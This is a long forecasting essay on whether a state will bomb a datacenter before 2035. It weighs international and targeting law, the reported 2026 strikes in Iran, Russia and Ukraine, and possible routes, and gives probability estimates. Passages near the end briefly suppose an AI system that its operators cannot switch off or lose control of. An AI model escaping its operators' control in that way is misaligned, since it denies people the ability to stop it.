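A government can often damage a rival's computing without bombing anything. Ukrainian hackers once destroyed the data in a Russian datacenter with links to the military, according to Georgia Tech. Limits on chip sales and the loss of skilled engineers have slowed Russia's AI for years, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?* Companies can also cut off a customer, as Microsoft did in autumn 2025 when it withdrew Unit 8200's access to some of its cloud services. That was quicker and cheaper than bombing a datacenter in the Netherlands would have been. This option is mostly available to the United States, because its companies own the largest clouds.

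Cyberattacks are also easier to justify legally than airstrikes. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* considers a cyber operation that disrupted payments and customer service at Wildberries, Russia's largest online retailer. The company recovered within days and its systems were intact, so the operation did not count as an attack under the laws of war and was not subject to the rules on choosing targets, as any bombing would be.

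Quieter means fail when the rival isolates its systems, smuggles in chips, or rebuilds faster than saboteurs can do damage. Even when they fail, they may delay an airstrike for a long time. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Israel and the United States didn't bomb the nuclear programme until 2025. If sabotage of a rival's AI began today and followed the same timetable, the bombing would come in the early 2040s. AI is advancing much faster than Iran's programme did, so the delay would probably be shorter, but the comparison is still some evidence against an airstrike before 2035.

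The wars of 2026 weakened this barrier for the states fighting them. Russia and Ukraine both have capable hackers but chose drones and missiles anyway, partly because a burned server can't be restored. In Tehran the two methods seem to have been used together, with a cyberattack on Bank Sepah the day before the missile strike. Outside a war, the main advantage of hacking is that the victim may not be sure who did it, and nothing in 2026 reduced that advantage.

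### Would it be legal to start?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans states from using force against one another. A state may still use force in self-defence against an armed attack, under Article 51, or with authorisation from the UN Security Council. The Council could not realistically authorise a strike on an American or Chinese AI project, because both countries can veto its resolutions. The Charter would also make an international ban on advanced AI harder to enforce. Countries that sign such a ban can consent to strikes on their own territory, but they can't remove the Charter's protection from a country that hasn't signed.

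An attacker would therefore have to claim self-defence. On the traditional view, a state may strike before it is attacked only when the attack is about to begin. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, defends a looser test in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* (2025). He argues that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction have made the traditional rule too strict, since the victim might get no warning. Under his test, a state may strike first if its enemy has committed itself to attacking, has the means to do so, and will soon be impossible to stop. If any of these conditions is missing, the strike is preventive and has no legal basis.

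Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 is the best recent test of how broadly these conditions can be interpreted. The table summarizes Schmitt's discussion of that attack, then applies his conditions to a rival's AI project, which he doesn't consider.

| Condition | Iran's nuclear programme, June 2025 | A rival's superintelligence project |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy is committed to attacking | Disputed. Iran's leaders had called for Israel's destruction for decades, but some lawyers think they were mainly addressing Iranians | Very weak. Building powerful AI is not a decision to attack anyone |
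| It has the means, or will very soon | Disputed. American intelligence said Iran wasn't building a bomb, but its uranium stockpile was at a record level | Weak. Nobody knows whether or when the AI would produce a decisive weapon |
| This is the last chance to stop it | Disputed. Iran could have hidden a finished bomb underground, but talks with the United States were due two days later | Arguable, if AI progress were about to become too fast to stop |

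Schmitt concluded that a lawyer could reasonably argue either side, but that Israel's side needed a fairly generous reading of all three conditions. He was willing to read them generously because a nuclear attack could have destroyed Israel. He also thought that if Iran's leaders didn't mean their threats, Iran should bear the risk of being misunderstood.

Even that generosity would not much help a state that bombed an AI project. Neither the United States nor China has threatened to destroy the other with superintelligence, so there is no such threat for an attacker to have misunderstood. The attacker would also have to show that negotiation and other peaceful measures had failed or were unlikely to work. Its best argument would rest on the third condition, because supporters of MAIM think there may be a last moment to act. But acting at the last moment isn't enough unless the attacker can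 show that what it was trying to prevent was an armed attack.

A government could also argue that it was already at war and needed no new justification, as the US State Department did about Iran in 2026. The late Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein held that a state fighting in self-defence may keep fighting until its enemy is no longer a military threat. Schmitt agreed that Israel and Iran had long been at war by June 2025, but he thought Israel still needed a new justification because the fighting had paused and nuclear sites were a new kind of target. The United States could not use this argument against China, because the two countries are not at war.

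The international response to preventive strikes has softened over time. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, with the United States voting against its ally. In 2025 the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran's nuclear sites. A state with a powerful ally now has less reason to fear international condemnation, though this doesn't make such strikes legal.

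### Which datacenters may an army hit?

A separate body of law, the law of armed conflict, governs what each side may attack once a conflict exists, whoever started it. An army may attack only military objectives, and everything else is civilian. An ordinary building becomes a military objective if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would offer "a definite military advantage" at the time.

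Just Security's March analysis, by Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt, finds the first test fairly easy to meet. A datacenter passes if it stores intelligence, helps plan operations or runs AI for the enemy's forces. It can also pass if the attacker has reliable evidence that the enemy will use it in these ways. The second test depends on what destroying the building would change. If the enemy keeps copies elsewhere, the attacker still gains something, but much less.

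In July, after Ukraine hit two Wildberries warehouses, Schmitt explained the tests again in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*. The two articles are enough to settle most of the cases in this table.

| What the datacenter does | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| Runs targeting software for the enemy's army | Yes |
| Trained a military AI model before the war and now does only civilian work | No |
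| Belongs to a company with a military contract but does no military work itself | No |
| Could be converted to military use one day | No, unless there is reliable evidence that the enemy plans to do it |
| Earns money that helps to pay for the war | No, according to most states, though the United States takes a broader view |
| Is in the same company as another datacenter that does military work | No, because each building has to pass separately |

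The dispute over economic targets matters most for strikes like those on Yandex. The United States says that an army may attack things that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil for export. Most states and scholars reject this because it would make nearly every business in a country at war a target. Schmitt also says that economic damage or pressure on the enemy to negotiate is not a military advantage. In Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026), retired colonel Rustem Klupov said that Russia's strikes were meant to disrupt the infrastructure behind Ukraine's state, military and economy. Only the disruption to the military would help Russia's legal case. Propaganda doesn't help Ukraine's case either, since lawyers quoted in EuroZprávy.cz say that hosting bots is not enough to make a datacenter a lawful target.

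Even if a datacenter passes both tests, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage (proportionality), and the attacker must take all feasible steps to reduce that harm (precautions).

Suppose a building holds 10,000 servers, 200 of them run the enemy's targeting software, and a hospital uses some of the rest. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building is a military objective, so the attacker can ignore the loss of the 9,800 civilian servers. The Red Cross says the attacker must count that loss as civilian harm. Both views require the attacker to count harm to the night staff and any foreseeable deaths of patients because the hospital lost its records. Neither counts mere inconvenience, such as Klonowska and Schmitt's example of people in Dubai who couldn't reach their bank accounts. If the enemy could switch its software to another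 site within an hour, the strike would bring little military advantage, so less civilian harm would be enough to make it illegal.

In the Red Cross's view, the attacker must also look for less harmful methods. If hackers could shut down the 200 servers, the army would have to use hacking instead of a bomb. Such alternatives are therefore a legal barrier to an airstrike as well as a practical one.

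Lawyers still disagree about whether to assess parts of a building separately. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* argues for assessing the structure, the servers and the data separately. Schmitt would protect the civilian part of a building if the attacker could hit only the military part, but he admits that this is a minority position. An attacker rarely has that choice with a fire-prone server hall, because a bomb will usually ruin everything in it.

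### Did the strikes of 2026 pass?

Under the laws of war, a building is presumed civilian in case of doubt. Iran reportedly struck Amazon's datacenters to find out what they did for the enemy, but an attacker has to establish this before striking. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were illegal if no army was using the buildings or about to use them. They don't decide whether that was the case, because Iran may have known something that the public doesn't.

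Moffet and Travers are harsher, calling Iran's strikes "likely war crimes" and saying that attacking datacenters is generally prohibited. They argue that the strikes might have been indiscriminate even if American forces had been using the Amazon sites, because a drone can't pick out the military servers. They also report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two datacenters in Tehran on 5 March. If so, those two countries first hit a datacenter on the sixth day of the war, not the twelfth, when the missile struck Bank Sepah. Moffet and Travers think such strikes may well be illegal too, but say there is too little information to be sure.

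The point about the missing evidence is well founded. The general prohibition goes further than most lawyers would, because they hold that a single important military use can make the whole building a target. Whether anyone committed a war crime also depends on what the commanders knew, which Iran has not disclosed.

The main legal study of the strikes in Ukraine and Russia, Milanovic and Schmitt's *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (2026), examines four questions about both countries' attacks. According to ANNA News, a pro-Russian outlet, Milanovic and Schmitt think Ukraine's strikes may be illegal because Kyiv hasn't confirmed that the buildings had a military use. In its headline, ANNA states as fact that Ukraine is breaking international law and doesn't mention Russia. The criticism of Ukraine is still plausible. Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI also said that the strikes probably break the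 law, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*, a Romanian summary of the Politico report.

Russia has been more careful to name a military user for each building. It said, for example, that Ukrainian military intelligence used a site belonging to the company Datagroup. If that were true, the site would probably be a military objective, but Russia's claim is poor evidence. Russia would also have to weigh the military advantage of a strike against the deaths it would cause. A Russian drone that hit a datacenter in a Kyiv business district killed four people in the area, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation*.

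*Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), written for the ICT4Peace Foundation, points out that outsiders will rarely be able to check claims like Russia's because cloud companies hide where work runs. An attacker usually can't see inside a datacenter either. If armies took the rule about doubt seriously, most commercial datacenters would be off limits most of the time, and only a state whose spies had already got into the system could be confident enough to strike.

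A peacetime attack on a rival's AI project would have to pass these tests as well as the Charter's. It would probably fail, because a datacenter that trains a commercial model isn't contributing to military action while there is no war. The attacker could point to future military use, but would need evidence of a definite plan to use that particular datacenter for military purposes.

### Does the law restrain anyone?

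Governments use the law to justify what they have already done. Iran, Russia and Ukraine all said that the enemy's forces relied on the servers, which is roughly what the first test requires, but none has published much proof. A Russian commentator in Argumenty i Fakty called datacenters absolutely legitimate targets, arguing that most of their capacity goes to the fighting, but he also gave no evidence.

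Punishment hasn't worked well either. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Russia's former defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, and its top general, Valery Gerasimov, over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid. Russia doesn't recognise the court and was still bombing the grid in February 2026. That month, Ukraine's largest private power company counted its ninth major attack since October, according to The Independent's *Ukraine says Russia is illegally targeting the power grid*.

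Ukraine has more reason to listen because it needs Western help. In 2024 an American defence official told Congress that Washington had raised concerns with Kyiv about attacks on critical infrastructure. Ukraine hit refineries, ports and warehouses anyway. It waited more than four years before it started hitting datacenters, but it is impossible to tell how much of that delay was due to legal caution and how much to a shortage of drones.

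The law seems to have had more effect on where armies keep their data. States must take feasible steps to keep civilians away from military objectives, and some store military data separately. South Korea runs a separate datacenter for defence, so when North Korea hacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Amazon sells the Pentagon portable datacenters that can run independently of Amazon's civilian ones. These arrangements also protect military secrets, which may be the stronger motive.

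The law seems unlikely to stop a government that has already decided to strike. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter would not stop one that sincerely believed a rival was weeks from superintelligence. The law probably has more effect while ministers are still arguing, because it gives opponents of a strike a reason to prefer sanctions or hacking, and it gives allies a reason to refuse the use of their bases.

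### Will wartime strikes make peacetime strikes easier?

Datacenter strikes quickly became common in 2026. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), described the March attacks as the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial datacenters. By autumn, internet traffic analyst Doug Madory had told Stokel-Walker that 2026 would be the first year in which such strikes became commonplace. CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres* says Ukraine followed a precedent set by Iran. Lokker and Moyer warn that blurring the line between civilian and military targets sets a dangerous precedent for future conflicts.

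They are probably right about future conflicts, but it's less clear that the precedent extends to countries at peace. Armies have bombed power stations, bridges and refineries in many wars, yet states still very rarely bomb the power stations of countries they aren't fighting. The rules protecting those buildings have weakened, but governments haven't become much more willing to start wars over them. If datacenters simply become another target of this kind, the weaker rules will matter mainly for the new-war and broad readings.

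Some of it could still carry over into peacetime. The Modern War Institute expects the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets in defence planning. A leader who asked for a limited way to punish another state might now find a datacenter among the options, which would not have happened ten years ago. That justifies slightly raising the estimate for the strict reading, but all the barriers to starting a fight would remain.

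Faster targeting could increase the danger to datacenters once a war has begun. American forces reportedly hit about 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours with help from AI. Buzatu calculates that having people review even 500 recommendations a day, for 15 to 30 minutes each, would take 125 to 250 hours of work. Checking whether an army uses a particular datacenter could easily take more than 30 minutes, so a rushed review is likely to miss mistakes.

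Proposals for new protections have been modest. The law already gives dams, dykes and nuclear power stations extra protection, but as of early December 2026 no government appears to have proposed the same for datacenters that hospitals or water systems depend on. In October, *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) examined the defender's duties and argued that where states put datacenters in peacetime, and how they protect them, may decide how much danger civilians face in a war. Later that month, CEOBS urged governments and armed forces to find specific ways to limit the harm, including pollution from burning batteries, fuel and cables. Euronews' *Why are data centres becoming military targets?* (2026) reports a UN adviser's view that Europe should slow its plans for "AI factories", its large public computing sites.

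The most developed idea came earlier, in March, when Buzatu proposed that states keep military and civilian computing apart, and that governments, companies and campaigners negotiate shared standards. Her model is the Montreux Document of 2008, a non-binding text on how the law applies to private military companies. Moffet and Travers also want military and civilian computing separated, and compare a datacenter that serves an army to a munitions factory in a residential area.

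Moving military AI into separate datacenters would protect civilians, but it might not reduce the number of strikes. It would remove most of an enemy's legal doubts about bombing those datacenters. It would also make them more tempting targets in a crisis, since an attacker could destroy them without cutting off banks or hospitals.

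## Where could a qualifying strike come from before 2035?

A state might bomb a datacenter because it wants to destroy that particular building, or because it is at war and the datacenter is one of many targets. Most of the strict answers in the table below depend on which reason applies. The new-war answers assume a forecast made in December 2026.

| Route | Likeliest target | Is the datacenter the reason? | Strict | New-war | Broad |
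|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States or Israel resumes full-scale war with Iran | American-owned sites in the Gulf, state and university sites in Iran | No | No | No, unless the present war has properly ended first | Yes |
| Russia hits one datacenter in a NATO country | A site that hosts Ukrainian systems | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| Russia and NATO go to war | Government and telecoms datacenters | No | No | Yes | Yes |
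| China attacks Taiwan | Government and telecoms datacenters | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| India and Pakistan fight again | A site with military users | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Two other countries go to war | Varies | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A limited strike on a site accused of hosting cyberattacks or military AI | A datacenter in a much weaker country | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A state bombs a datacenter on its own territory | An AI or telecoms site that it can't otherwise shut down | Yes | Yes, if there is no civil war | Yes, unless it is part of an old civil war | Yes |
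| A preventive strike against superintelligence | The rival's largest AI datacenters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement of a ban on advanced AI | An illegal AI datacenter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What is left of the truce with Iran?

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the lifting of sanctions. *The US is striking Iran again* (Yeung and Lendon, 2026) reports that by 9 July each side claimed to have hit dozens of the other's targets within 48 hours. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal, as *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (Xinhua, 2026) notes.

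The United States and Iran are now fighting over the Strait of Hormuz. The US Navy has blockaded Iran's ports since July, and Iran attacks ships that try to leave the Gulf under American protection. In early December the fighting was the fiercest since the summer, according to American officials quoted by Swan, Schmitt and Bergman in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*. Iranian drones and missiles had hit at least 15 commercial ships in the second half of November. American aircraft had struck missile and air defence sites along the strait almost every other day for ten days. The Pentagon doesn't announce how often it strikes, which probably explains why The Rio Times found no confirmed American strike in the twelve days before 29 November.

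The truce holds only in the sense that neither side has resumed bombing the other's cities and industry on the scale of March. Iranian officials say privately that they don't want to restart an all-out war, and President Trump has not decided whether to resume major combat. Israel's caretaker prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, is pressing for a campaign against suspected nuclear and chemical weapons sites and Iran's energy infrastructure. In late November Trump learned that Israel might go to war alone.

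A single incident could also restart the larger war. An American F-16 went down near the strait on 4 December, and Trump said "maybe it was hit". The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 281* (2026) reports Iran's claim that another American F-16 accidentally shot it down. When an Iranian drone hit an American helicopter in June, the United States responded with a wave of strikes, according to Reuters' *US F-16 fighter jet goes down near Iran* (2026).

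Diplomacy between the United States and Iran has stalled but not ended. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that talks were still possible if Washington was serious, and that the June memorandum could be their basis. By late August, Trump had lost interest in reviving that deal on its original terms, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), but Qatar and Pakistan are still mediating.

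### Threats that Iran has not carried out

Iran has threatened to attack AI datacenters if the larger war resumes. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that "this time we will also target artificial intelligence data centers", and that every American family would lose money as a result. CNN published the interview on 29 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026).

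Rezaei's threat was narrower than some headlines suggested. It depended on new American strikes and concerned sites in the Middle East (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He named no datacenter on American soil, and Iran couldn't reach one with the weapons it has used in the Gulf (Tom's Hardware, *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers*).

The most prominent target would be Stargate UAE, OpenAI's $30 billion AI datacenter project near Abu Dhabi. Iran threatened to annihilate it earlier in the war but isn't known to have attacked it. The campus was to cover ten square miles and eventually draw 5 gigawatts, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Because of the war, the Emirates now plan to build a network of smaller, hardened sites instead, as Stan (2026) explains in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI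 data centre*.

Iran has a mixed record of carrying out its threats. It put Amazon on a target list in March and then hit Amazon's sites again. But *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the datacenters Iran has hit in the Emirates and Bahrain were not AI datacenters. The fighting around Hormuz has become much worse since Iran made a similar warning in October, but its last known strike on a datacenter was in July. Iran seems to be saving this threat for a full-scale war, which makes sense because threatening a datacenter can't deter an American attack once the datacenter has been destroyed.

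About half a dozen analysts told CNN that a wide and sustained attack could seriously damage the Gulf's economies but would spare America's, according to *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian summary by Știrile ProTV. The six Gulf monarchies have about 115 datacenters, so an attacker would have many targets.

### Why a resumed war would probably be the same war

If Iran hit Stargate UAE next month, the strike would qualify only under the broad reading. American aircraft are bombing Iran several times a week, so the conflict hasn't ended. Journalists also treat it as one continuous war, and AsiaOne's *F-16 fighter jet goes down over the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) describes it as lasting more than nine months.

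The blockade would keep the conflict open even if both sides stopped shooting for a few weeks. Enikos' *Σε «καλή κατάσταση» ο πιλότος του αμερικανικού F-16 που συνετρίβη στο Ορμούζ* (2026) reproduces a post that US Senator Tammy Duckworth wrote after the F-16 went down, which says "A blockade is an act of war." She was arguing for Congress to cut off funding, but the legal point is sound, because a navy that stops another country's shipping by force is still conducting hostile operations.

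If the war with Iran properly ends, another strike becomes less likely in the near future, but a later one could count. For example, if the two sides signed a final agreement in 2027, the blockade ended, shipping recovered and nobody fired for three years, a war that began in 2030 would be new. A strike that singled out a datacenter in that war would count under the new-war reading.

A shorter peace would lead to an argument like the one over whether the June 2025 war had ended. If Trump declared the present war over and the bombing resumed eight months later, traders could again quote American officials to support either side of that argument.

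The Houthis, the armed movement that controls Yemen's capital, Sanaa, fired missiles at Saudi Arabia on the night after the F-16 went down, and Saudi-led aircraft bombed Sanaa. Saudi Arabia is planning about 3.8 gigawatts of datacenters, more than any of its Gulf neighbours. A Houthi missile on one wouldn't meet the strict or new-war reading, because the Houthis and Saudi Arabia are already fighting. It also wouldn't be a state's airstrike unless Iran had overall control of the Houthis.

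### Russia and the NATO countries

At about 2.30 a.m. on 18 October 2026, a fire broke out on the grounds of a datacenter in Vilnius, Lithuania. A security guard put it out before it did serious damage. The arsonists were probably targeting the site's Starlink antennas rather than the servers. SpaceX rents space at the site, which belongs to the company Delska, for its Starlink satellite internet service. Ukraine uses the nine antennas there, according to Daily Baltic's *Police identify two suspects in attempted Starlink arson in Vilnius* (2026).

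Lithuanian police connect the fire to two others. Arsonists attacked Starlink equipment in Poland on 23 September, and on 9 October they destroyed three antennas and damaged five at a satellite station near Sofia, according to The Insider's *Lithuanian police connect Starlink arson attacks in three EU countries*. Two men who live in Germany are in custody there, and Lithuanian prosecutors suspect them of terrorism offences. Lithuania's prime minister described the fire as part of Russia's hybrid warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open war. Police are still investigating whether Russia was involved. Moscow has called similar accusations baseless, according to Newsbeast's *Διώξεις σε δύο υπόπτους για απόπειρα εμπρησμού σε σταθμό του Starlink*.

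CEOBS accepts that Starlink was the likelier target, but still takes the fire as a sign that datacenters have become targets for hybrid warfare. That seems too strong, because the same group appears to have set the fire and attacked a satellite station in Bulgaria. The pattern points to Starlink as the target, and the datacenter in Vilnius may have been hit only because the antennas were there.

If Russia did order the fires, they suggest why it might not need an airstrike. Two men with no ties to Lithuania travelled there the day before the attempt in Vilnius and left afterwards. A government can deny such an attack for months while police investigate. The Vilnius attempt failed, partly because someone had warned the company, but the attack near Sofia did real damage, with no sign of a military response from NATO.

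If Russia moved from arson to an airstrike, it would most likely use a single drone. A drone entered Lithuania on the same day as the fire, and the prime minister called a meeting to discuss both, according to Daily Baltic's *Police continue search for suspects in attempted arson at SpaceX premises* (2026). A similar drone might hit a Polish datacenter to which Ukrainian companies had moved their servers, and Russia might blame a navigation error. Even if King concluded that the strike was deliberate, he would have to decide whether it was part of an existing conflict. Russia and Poland aren't at war, which favours YES, but Russia would have chosen the building because of its war with Ukraine. A strike on a datacenter that served only Poland's forces would be a much clearer case.

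An open war between Russia and NATO would be a new war, and Russia would probably hit datacenters in it, because it has been bombing them in Ukraine since September. Tetiana Trach, a researcher at the Institute for the Study of War, says in The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) that Moscow is looking for new kinds of targets because its 2026 offensives failed. If Trach is right, datacenters are in more danger in a stalled war than in one that either side is winning quickly.

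### Taiwan, India and Pakistan

A war over Taiwan is less likely than another clash between India and Pakistan, but would be much more likely to include strikes on datacenters. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. War could follow a move towards formal independence, a collision at sea, or a decision in Beijing that waiting had become riskier than attacking. China would want to cut Taiwan's government off from its forces, its people and foreign help, so government and telecoms datacenters are the most likely targets. It might spare some of them, since it would want working banks and telephones if it expected to govern the island.

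China might well begin an attack on Taiwan with a blockade. If it bombed a datacenter three weeks later, the strike would count under the new-war reading but not the strict one. China and Taiwan never signed a peace treaty after the Chinese civil war, but they have not fought for decades, so it would be unreasonable to call a new invasion part of the old war.

India and Pakistan have bombed each other twice since 2019, both times in response to an attack by militants in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Another such attack could come at any time. A new round of strikes would be better seen as a new conflict than as a continuation of the four days of fighting in May 2025. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said after that fighting that India had only paused its operation, which could support the opposite view. But a pause without strikes or a blockade looks much more like an end after a year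 and a half than it did after a week.

A war between India and Pakistan would probably have to last longer or escalate faster than the 2025 conflict before either side attacked datacenters. That year the two sides mostly attacked alleged militant camps, air bases and air defences. But restraint about datacenters can disappear quickly. A pro-war Russian blogger quoted by the Kyiv Independent said that Russia and Ukraine had informally treated them as off limits until Vladimir Putin chose to end that restraint. That overlooks Russia's 2022 missile strike on a Ukrainian government datacenter, but Ukraine did hit Yandex only fifteen days after Russia's September raid. If Pakistan hit an Indian datacenter on the second day of a war, India might retaliate against a Pakistani one sooner than that.

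India and Pakistan could reduce this danger by adding datacenters to an unusual agreement they already have. They agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January.

### When the datacenter is the reason

The most plausible strict case is a limited strike on a datacenter that the attacker says is hosting cyberattacks or military AI. The trigger might be a cyberattack that killed people, for example by shutting down hospitals, or intelligence that an enemy was running its targeting software there. No government appears to have threatened a named site in this way outside a war. The United States' attack on the al-Shifa factory shows how such a strike could happen. It followed a recent atrocity, hit a weak country, relied on disputed intelligence and used missiles that put no pilots at risk.

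Hacking is a poor reason to bomb a datacenter, because a strike would hurt the hosting company more than the hackers. Hackers usually rent servers in several countries, some of them friendly to the victim, and they can move quickly, as some of the bots on Yandex's cloud did in October.

A datacenter that runs military AI is a more plausible target, because the AI may depend on secure rooms and chips that are hard to replace. A government planning a peacetime raid would surely also use the wartime argument that such a datacenter is a military objective.

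Israel is the most likely attacker, since it has carried out more peacetime raids on strategic sites than any other country. If the Iran war ended in 2027, and in 2031 Israel bombed a single Iranian datacenter that it said was used to design missiles, the strike would closely resemble the raid on Osirak, and King would probably count it. The same raid in January 2027 would be part of the present war.

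A government could also bomb a datacenter on its own territory, but it would rarely have a reason to, because it can normally send the police, cut the power or arrest the owners. Aircraft become useful only where the government has lost control of the ground. That usually means a civil war, and a strike during one wouldn't count under a strict reading of the question. The narrow exceptions are a strike in the first hours of a coup, or a strike on an AI system that its operators can't or won't switch off while armed guards keep everyone else out. Neither situation seemed close in December 2026.

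A great power could bomb a rival's largest AI datacenters to stop that rival from building superintelligence, though at present this would mean attacking the United States or China. Countries in an international agreement banning advanced AI could bomb a datacenter used to violate it, but no such agreement exists.

### As computing spreads

Datacenters now exist in 179 countries, according to CEOBS. Most of those countries have no nuclear weapons, and few could hit back at a great power. As more of them acquire datacenters that matter to an army or an AI company, a limited strike becomes easier to imagine.

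The same change could make a preventive strike against superintelligence less dangerous to the attacker. If an American company trained its best model in Abu Dhabi, a rival could attack that project without striking US territory. The Emirates' decision to split up Stargate UAE makes such a strike less attractive, because each site would hold less of the project.

War in the Gulf may also push datacenters towards other places that could see wars. Higher insurance and protection costs may lead companies to choose India or Singapore instead, according to an analysis from the American magazine Responsible Statecraft, relayed in the Vietnamese article *Iran đang nắm trong tay “quân bài quyền lực đáng sợ*. Datacenters in India would give Pakistan more targets in any future war with India. Singapore would be safer for a company worried about missiles because it has no comparable enemy.

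A datacenter's military use is a stronger reason to attack it in wartime than in peacetime. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington gave Iran a reason to attack Gulf datacenters by first treating investment in them as a test of loyalty and then making them dual-use for its own armed forces. Putting the servers on a military base might remove legal doubt about attacking them, but it would make an isolated strike riskier because the attacker would be bombing another country's armed forces directly.

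Datacenters on bases would also cause trouble for King. Iran has fired drones at American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait, and in November one destroyed the radar of an air defence battery. If a similar barrage burned down a server hall, someone would have to show that the attacker was aiming at the servers and not at the base. Moving datacenters onto bases therefore makes a qualifying strike more likely under the broad and new-war readings but hardly changes the likelihood under the strict one.

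### Which routes are likeliest?

Under the strict reading, the most likely route is a limited strike on a site linked to military AI or cyberattacks, which needs only one angry government, a weak target and a few missiles. A single Russian strike on a NATO country's datacenter is second. Russia already has the motive and the drones, but it would have to act more boldly than it has so far, and King might not count the result. A preventive strike against superintelligence is third, though it could move up faster than any other route if AI progress frightened a government badly enough. The least likely routes are a state striking its own territory and the enforcement of a ban, and there is too little evidence to rank one above the other.

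The order for new wars is quite different. A war between two countries that the table doesn't name probably comes first. Five of the nine air campaigns that began between 2022 and early 2026 were between such pairs, including Thailand and Cambodia. A later war with Iran is next, because both sides have already hit datacenters and have repeatedly resumed fighting since 2024. The present war would have to end first. Taiwan comes third and India and Pakistan fourth, but they are close because the less likely war would do more damage to datacenters. A war between Russia and NATO is the least likely of these, and the limited strike ranks near it.

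Under the broad reading, the next strike will almost certainly come from Russia or Ukraine, which have been bombing each other's datacenters since September. The Iran war is the second most likely source, and all others are far less likely.

For the strict reading, the most important sign that would change these rankings is a head of government publicly naming a particular building and demanding that it shut down.

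| Route | It becomes more likely if | It becomes less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, in the present war | Trump or Israel orders major attacks, or Iran tells workers to leave named datacenters | The blockade ends and ships pass through Hormuz freely |
| Iran, in a later war | A final agreement holds for a year or more, then a new nuclear or chemical weapons crisis begins | The present war continues into the 2030s, or a peace deal includes inspections that both sides accept |
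| Russia against one site in a NATO country | Russian officials name foreign datacenters that serve Ukraine, or drones start coming down near them | The war in Ukraine ends, or Ukrainian companies bring their servers home |
| Russia and NATO at war | Russian and NATO forces exchange fire and neither side backs down | Russia withdraws troops from NATO's borders |
| China and Taiwan | China stops commercial ships, cuts undersea cables or calls up reservists | Beijing and Taipei resume official talks |
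| India and Pakistan | Militants kill many civilians, or either side starts hitting power and telecoms sites | The two countries add datacenters to their nuclear agreement |
| Two other countries | A border clash spreads to cities far from the front | Outside powers stop new wars within days |
| A limited strike | A government publishes evidence against one site and gives its host a deadline | The host country raids the site or lets foreign investigators in |
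| A state's own territory | Operators lose control of an AI system, or armed men hold a datacenter against the police | Regulators gain a reliable way to cut the power remotely |
| Superintelligence | Leaders call a rival's AI project a threat to their country's survival, or frontier training moves to small countries | The United States and China agree to inspect each other's datacenters |
| A ban on advanced AI | A ban comes into force and a country with tens of thousands of advanced chips refuses to join | Talks on a ban fail, or every country with enough chips joins and complies |

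## What probability follows, and how does it compare with the markets?

The chance of a qualifying strike between 6 December 2026 and the end of 2034 (8.07 years) is about 10% on the strict reading, 60% on the new-war reading and 99% on the broad reading. These figures are the author's estimates, as are any inputs below without a named source or historical count.

The broad reading is the easiest to estimate, because Russia and Ukraine are still bombing each other's datacenters. Before the December strike in Dnipro, Russia's Defence Ministry had also claimed to have hit sites belonging to Vodafone, Omega Telecom, De Novo and the bank UkrSibbank, according to CNews, a Russian technology news site. Suppose there are two such strikes a month and a 5% monthly chance of a lasting ceasefire. The chance that the ceasefire comes before the next strike is then 0.05 / 2.05, or 2.4%. Even after a ceasefire,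 a later war could lead to a strike on a datacenter, so the chance of no strike before 2035 is about 1%.

### What can a clean record show?

No strike has yet met the strict reading. To turn that record into a probability, suppose that qualifying strikes arrive at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of getting through t years without one is e^(−λt). Nobody knows λ, so the calculation gives each possible rate a weight. The starting weights are called a prior, and a common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which weights each rate by 1/√λ and so favours low rates. T years without a strike multiply each weight by e^(−λT), which counts heavily against high rates. Averaging over all the rates gives

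chance of at least one strike in the next t years = 1 − √(T / (T + t)).

Commercial cloud computing is about 20 years old. With T = 20 and t = 8.07, the formula gives 1 − √(20 / 28.07), or about 16%.

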